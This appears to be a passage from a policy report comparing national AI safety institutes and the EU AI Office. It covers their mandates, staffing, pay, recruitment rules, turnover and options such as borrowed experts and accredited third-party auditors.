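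The rest of the act creates a great deal of other work because it covers products from spam filters to self-driving cars. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities they needed, and that technical standards bodies kept missing their deadlines. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed key obligations, with final deadlines in late 2027.

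This delay mostly concerns AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, so it may leave the Office more time for frontier models. But another part of the package could fill that time with everyday complaints about chatbots and search engines. In its original proposal of November 2025, the Commission wanted the Office to supervise AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms. The same paper rates the EU system's resilience as "adequate", one grade above Britain's, because many bodies share the work. It adds that most of them were not yet operating, so nobody knows how they would cope under pressure.

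### Five other institutes and their network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with organisations like Britain's. The five below all had "safety" in their names when they were founded, and none dropped the word in 2025.

| Country | Began | Where it sits | Early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government information-technology agency | Guides to evaluating and attacking AI systems |
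| Singapore | May 2024 | A university centre for digital trust | Test methods, safer model design, checks on AI-generated content |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | Risk evaluation, policy research |
| Canada | November 2024 | The innovation department, with two research organisations | Funding and carrying out research |
| India | January 2025 | The national AI programme, with a network of universities | Tools against bias and deepfakes |

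Most AI offices in other countries focus less on catastrophic risk than the UK institute does. Japan's 2024 evaluation guide lists ten things to check, including fairness, privacy, misinformation and data quality, and only the item on high-risk and unintended uses comes close to covering catastrophic risk. India designed its institute around local languages and social conditions. These priorities are sensible for countries that mostly use models developed elsewhere and whose institutes may have little chance of testing them before release.

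South Korea's institute has the strongest legal position of the five. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, expressly allows the science minister to run a safety institute but does not require it. Singapore's institute shows how a narrow body can begin inside a broader one, because the government gave the new title to a centre that already worked on privacy and other kinds of digital trust.

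The institutes' international network has changed its name as well. Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form it, and it first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes its coordinating role as increasingly nominal because the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing.

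The American institute replaced "safety" in its name with "innovation", the British institute with "security" and the network with "measurement", while the five smaller institutes kept "safety". The names are a poor guide to the work, since the British institute publishes more on loss of control than most of the institutes that still use the word. The network's new title may have helped to keep American officials involved, because it commits them only to better measurement.

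### The complaint that they watch the wrong risks

Many critics think these institutes pay too much attention to catastrophe. In 2024, a House of Lords committee concluded that British policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee advised the government to do more to promote AI's benefits and deal with near-term risks to security and society.

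Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) make the most detailed case in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. One unpublished audit examined a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk of neglect or abuse but in practice detected poverty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new institutes watch frontier models and have no mandate to examine systems like this one. They work for an auditing organisation, so they would benefit from more demand for audits, but the cases they describe are serious.

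Their account of the institutes is too sweeping. It fits Britain's institute fairly well, but India's works on bias and Japan's guide covers fairness. Their account also treats the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report and criticises its focus on frontier models. The report is a separate project, and its 2026 edition also covers present harms such as scams.

The British government replies that other bodies handle present harms. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the institute complements existing regulators and shares what it learns with Ofcom, which enforces online safety law. Lloyd of Effra's *AI Security Institute* (2025) also points to data protection, competition and equality law. The strength of this reply depends on how well those regulators work, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and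 the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it. The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes and about prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately harms Black and minority ethnic people.

Its main remedy is an AI bill and a new regulator. This would answer the complaint without taking staff away from work on catastrophic risks, if the regulator had its own budget. Giving the institute the same duties would be cheaper, but its experts on biological weapons and loss of control would then work beside colleagues with thousands of real victims to help, and ministers would find it hard to defend the posts that had no victims to help.

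## Evidence on staff and technical expertise

A government may lack an expert on biological weapons because it reassigned them to work on fraud, because they left for an AI company, or because they never joined. Supporters of narrow bodies expect specialists to prefer working with colleagues and managers who share their field. The US institute, the UK institute and the EU AI Office all cover only AI, but their success in recruiting has varied widely.

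### Three AI-only bodies compared

The figures below are from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| | US institute | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | Probably fewer than 70 (July) | About 200 (June) | Over 140 (June) |
| Technical staff | No public figure | Over 100 (June) | No public total; about 40 people in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Technical pay | Usual ceiling about $195,000 (2025) | £65,000–145,000 (September) | About $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) |
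| Recruitment | No team hiring (September) | Hiring testers of safeguards (September) | About 40 posts expected in 2027 |
| Who can apply | US citizens | Almost any nationality, for technical posts | EU citizens |
| Computing | No public figure | "Ample", but no figure | No public figure |

The British head count comes from *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from the AI Security Institute. Earlier, in August 2025, the institute counted about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer. If both counts used the same method, the institute's total staff fell while its technical staff grew, raising the technical share from about a third to half.

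The US institute does not publish a head count. The estimate in the table is based on Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times as much funding. The Associated Press reported eight times as much funding because it counted only the $10 million a year that Congress provides to the US institute. Transformer also counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over the 2025 and 2026 budget years, which brought the 2026 total to about $15 million.

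The second of those budget years ended on 30 September. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the same day, lists six teams, including one for cyber and one for chemistry and biology. None was hiring, and NIST gives no reason. The White House apparently wanted the institute to grow, since it had asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

The European Commission says its AI Office's safety unit has over 40 people, many with a background in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few weeks later, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a slightly lower number. Both figures are above the 28 people that an equal split of the planned staff would have given the unit. The safety and compliance units together had 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission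 Expands Staffing*. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the two units needed at least 200.

The largest gap in the evidence is on computing. The best guide to what a testing body needs is a May 2026 estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, that the US institute would need $84 million a year to do everything the White House had asked of it. IFP set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or between $5 million and $6 million a year. That is more than a third of the institute's total funding in 2026.

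### Pay and the speed of hiring

No government matches what AI companies pay. The companies often pay new PhDs twice the cap on most federal workers' pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If the cap is the $195,200 that IFP uses, a new PhD would earn about $390,000 and a senior researcher at least $976,000.

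The UK institute uses an allowance to pay more than the civil service scale permits. *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for people who test models' safeguards by attacking them, lists a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395 for the most senior recruits. The total of £145,000 is about $196,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025, almost exactly the usual American ceiling. Salaries therefore cannot explain why the British team is so much larger than the American one, but budgets can. IFP puts the full cost of an American technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing.

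Hiring rules also affect whom these bodies can recruit and how quickly. AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates British civil service hiring, let the UK institute skip the usual open competition for certain technical posts if it interviewed candidates rigorously and published the senior appointments. NIST also has a fast route, reserved for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", and used it to advertise a post on the US institute's frontier assessment team. In Brussels, hiring takes several months, and Transformer reports that some applicants took other jobs while they waited. The requirement for EU citizenship and informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities further reduce the number of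 candidates.

The EU Office was also slow to find technical leaders. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, contrasts it with the British and American institutes, which sought people with experience at leading AI companies from the start. Within about three months, the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI. MLex reported that the EU safety unit had no head until late 2025, when the job went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had filled it by August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*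 (2026).

### Why officials learn, and why they leave

Sean Gailmard and John Patty modelled the choice to become an expert in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). Their officials come in two kinds. Zealots care about policy, while slackers care only about pay and an easy life. Learning the job takes effort, and the knowledge is useful only inside the agency. Since the government pays officials the same whether they learn or not, slackers never bother. Zealots will learn if the legislature gives them discretion, meaning room to use their judgement, because they can then move policy towards what they want. In a simplified form, a zealot learns if:

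value of discretion per year × expected years in post > cost of learning

Gailmard and Patty conclude that secure jobs and control over policy both encourage officials to develop expertise. For example, if discretion is worth 1 unit a year to officials and learning takes effort equivalent to 3 units, only those who expect to stay more than three years will learn. Gailmard and Patty also conclude that a legislature cannot have neutral experts, because the people willing to become experts are those with strong views.

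Under the model, a narrow AI body seems to have one advantage, because it promises people who care about AI risk that they will work only on that. But the US institute offers them little discretion. Transformer reports that the institute's staff tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced its withdrawal in June, and that the results seem to have had little influence on the decision. That month the administration also stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments, which removed another reward that scientists value.

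Job security is weak in all three bodies. The EU Office offers new enforcement staff one-year contracts, which it can extend to a total of six years, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). British appointments made without open competition are for a fixed period. The US institute advertised a post that could last up to four years, but NIST warned that the recruit might have to serve a one-year trial. The recruit would then lose the job unless officials certified in writing that keeping them served the public interest.

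Gailmard and Patty assume that expertise has no value outside government, which is a poor assumption for AI. An official who learns how to break a model's safeguards can sell that skill to the model's developer. Training therefore makes officials more likely to leave, unless they care about public work or their knowledge is useful only to a government, such as intelligence about terrorist groups.

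*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, examined personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. It also found weaker evidence that some lower-ranking managers stayed longer, perhaps because vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion.

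Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu reached a different result in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found that departures among civil servants as a whole did not follow changes in the president's party. But when officials who managed government contracts served a president from the other party, cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% higher. The two studies are compatible if senior people leave while most others stay and work with less enthusiasm. Losing a few senior people could seriously damage a small AI body, and a head count would not show the loss of enthusiasm among those who stayed.

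Neither study compares narrow agencies with broad ones. An agency's outlook seems to matter more than how many subjects it covers, although a narrow body full of committed specialists may gain a political reputation more easily.

### What a small team loses and what a host can lend

Small teams are vulnerable to turnover even when politics is calm. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. A team of five has about a 26% chance of losing at least two members, while a group of 50 has about a one in a thousand chance of losing the same proportion, at least 20 people. These figures assume that people decide independently, but friends often leave together, and a political quarrel can drive out many people at once.

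The US institute's six teams must average fewer than 12 people each, so losing two biologists could halt a line of testing. ABC News mentions departures from the institute but gives no number, and the White House planned to take three of its senior officials. The UK's AI Security Institute has also lost leaders. Its *Careers* page lists Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director. No comparable turnover rates are available for the three bodies.

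A five-person AI team inside a broad agency would be just as fragile, unless the agency employed other people who could fill in. NIST's cybersecurity staff could cover some of the US institute's work, but few agencies have additional staff who specialize in how models deceive their testers.

Hosts can also offer a longer career, since an AI tester who wants a change can move to another job without leaving public service. In practice, the three bodies often get expertise in related fields from outside their hosts. IFP expects the US institute to develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons with the energy and homeland security departments, because NIST does not specialise in weapons. The EU Office gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency as well as from a cybersecurity unit in its own department.

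The rules for security clearance strengthen the case for such partnerships. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but the middle level of clearance usually requires at least two recent years of residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A recruit from abroad may therefore have to test a model for biological dangers without seeing the government's secret information about biological weapons. A partner agency can supply staff who already have clearance.

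However, a broad host agency can lose its own experts. NIST lost more than 700 positions after President Trump took office, according to CyberScoop. Its Information Technology Laboratory, the part closest to the institute's work, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left. If few people joined, that was nearly a quarter of its staff.

### Borrowing experts

A government could instead keep a small permanent staff and call in outside experts, as the Office of Technology Assessment did with its panels. The EU has gone furthest in this direction. Its Scientific Panel has 60 experts, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) explains that they serve two-year terms and that some have worked in industry. The UK institute has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams, and the US institute takes guest researchers.

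Outsiders bring skills that a government could not afford full-time, but many of them have worked for AI companies, still work with them or hope to work for them again. The UK institute's safeguard testers include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and new recruits may collaborate on research with Anthropic and OpenAI teams. These contacts help testers understand how a developer's safeguards work, but could also make them reluctant to embarrass a future employer. A researcher who owns shares in a developer has a more direct conflict of interest, because they lose money if a bad test result delays its product.

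Outside advisers are no safer from politics than officials are. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of experts who volunteered to advise federal agencies on science.

The Federation's plan for a national AI laboratory would place the experts in a federally funded research centre, which a contractor runs for a government department. The centre could set pay outside civil service scales, and its researchers would have more freedom to publish than many in industry have. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent centres took about 18 months to open. The Federation acknowledges past concerns about mission creep at such centres. Its plan makes the laboratory responsible for both AI security and promoting American exports, so the laboratory's mission could expand even if it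 worked only on AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) proposes that private auditors test AI models. Companies now test their own models or choose the firm that does. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and assign one to each audit, so developers could no longer pick a lenient auditor. Companies that opted in would pay fees into the system. The Federation argues that Congress needs such a body because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

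A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports having a neutral party assign auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck part of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not isolate the effect of assignment. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than an AI model's ability to deceive.

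Even with the clearinghouse, the government would need experts to write the standards and recognise poor audits, and those experts could probably earn more at an auditing firm. The scheme would also be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. A legal duty to commission audits, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would close that gap.

### How much the mandate explains

The EU AI Office was slow to find leaders, which shows that covering only AI does not guarantee expert leadership. Its safety unit still attracted Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. They joined a small group with a clear technical purpose inside an office with well over 100 responsibilities. A broad technology body could create a similar group, provided it let specialists run the group and choose their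 colleagues.

Both broad and narrow agencies also lost staff under President Trump. NIST, which covers many technologies, lost hundreds of people, and so did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which covers only one and has a statutory basis. The UK institute, which has the same AI-only mandate as the American one, increased its technical staff in roughly the same period. It had more money and more freedom to recruit foreigners, and ministers wanted its results.

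The pay gap limits every public body that needs AI specialists, whatever its scope. A narrow mandate probably helps with recruitment, because applicants know what they will work on, and it makes it harder for managers to spread specialists over unrelated subjects. Nobody has compared how long similar AI specialists stay in narrow and broad bodies, so the size of that advantage is unknown. The large differences among the three AI-only bodies suggest that budgets, hiring rules, technical leadership and political support matter more than scope.
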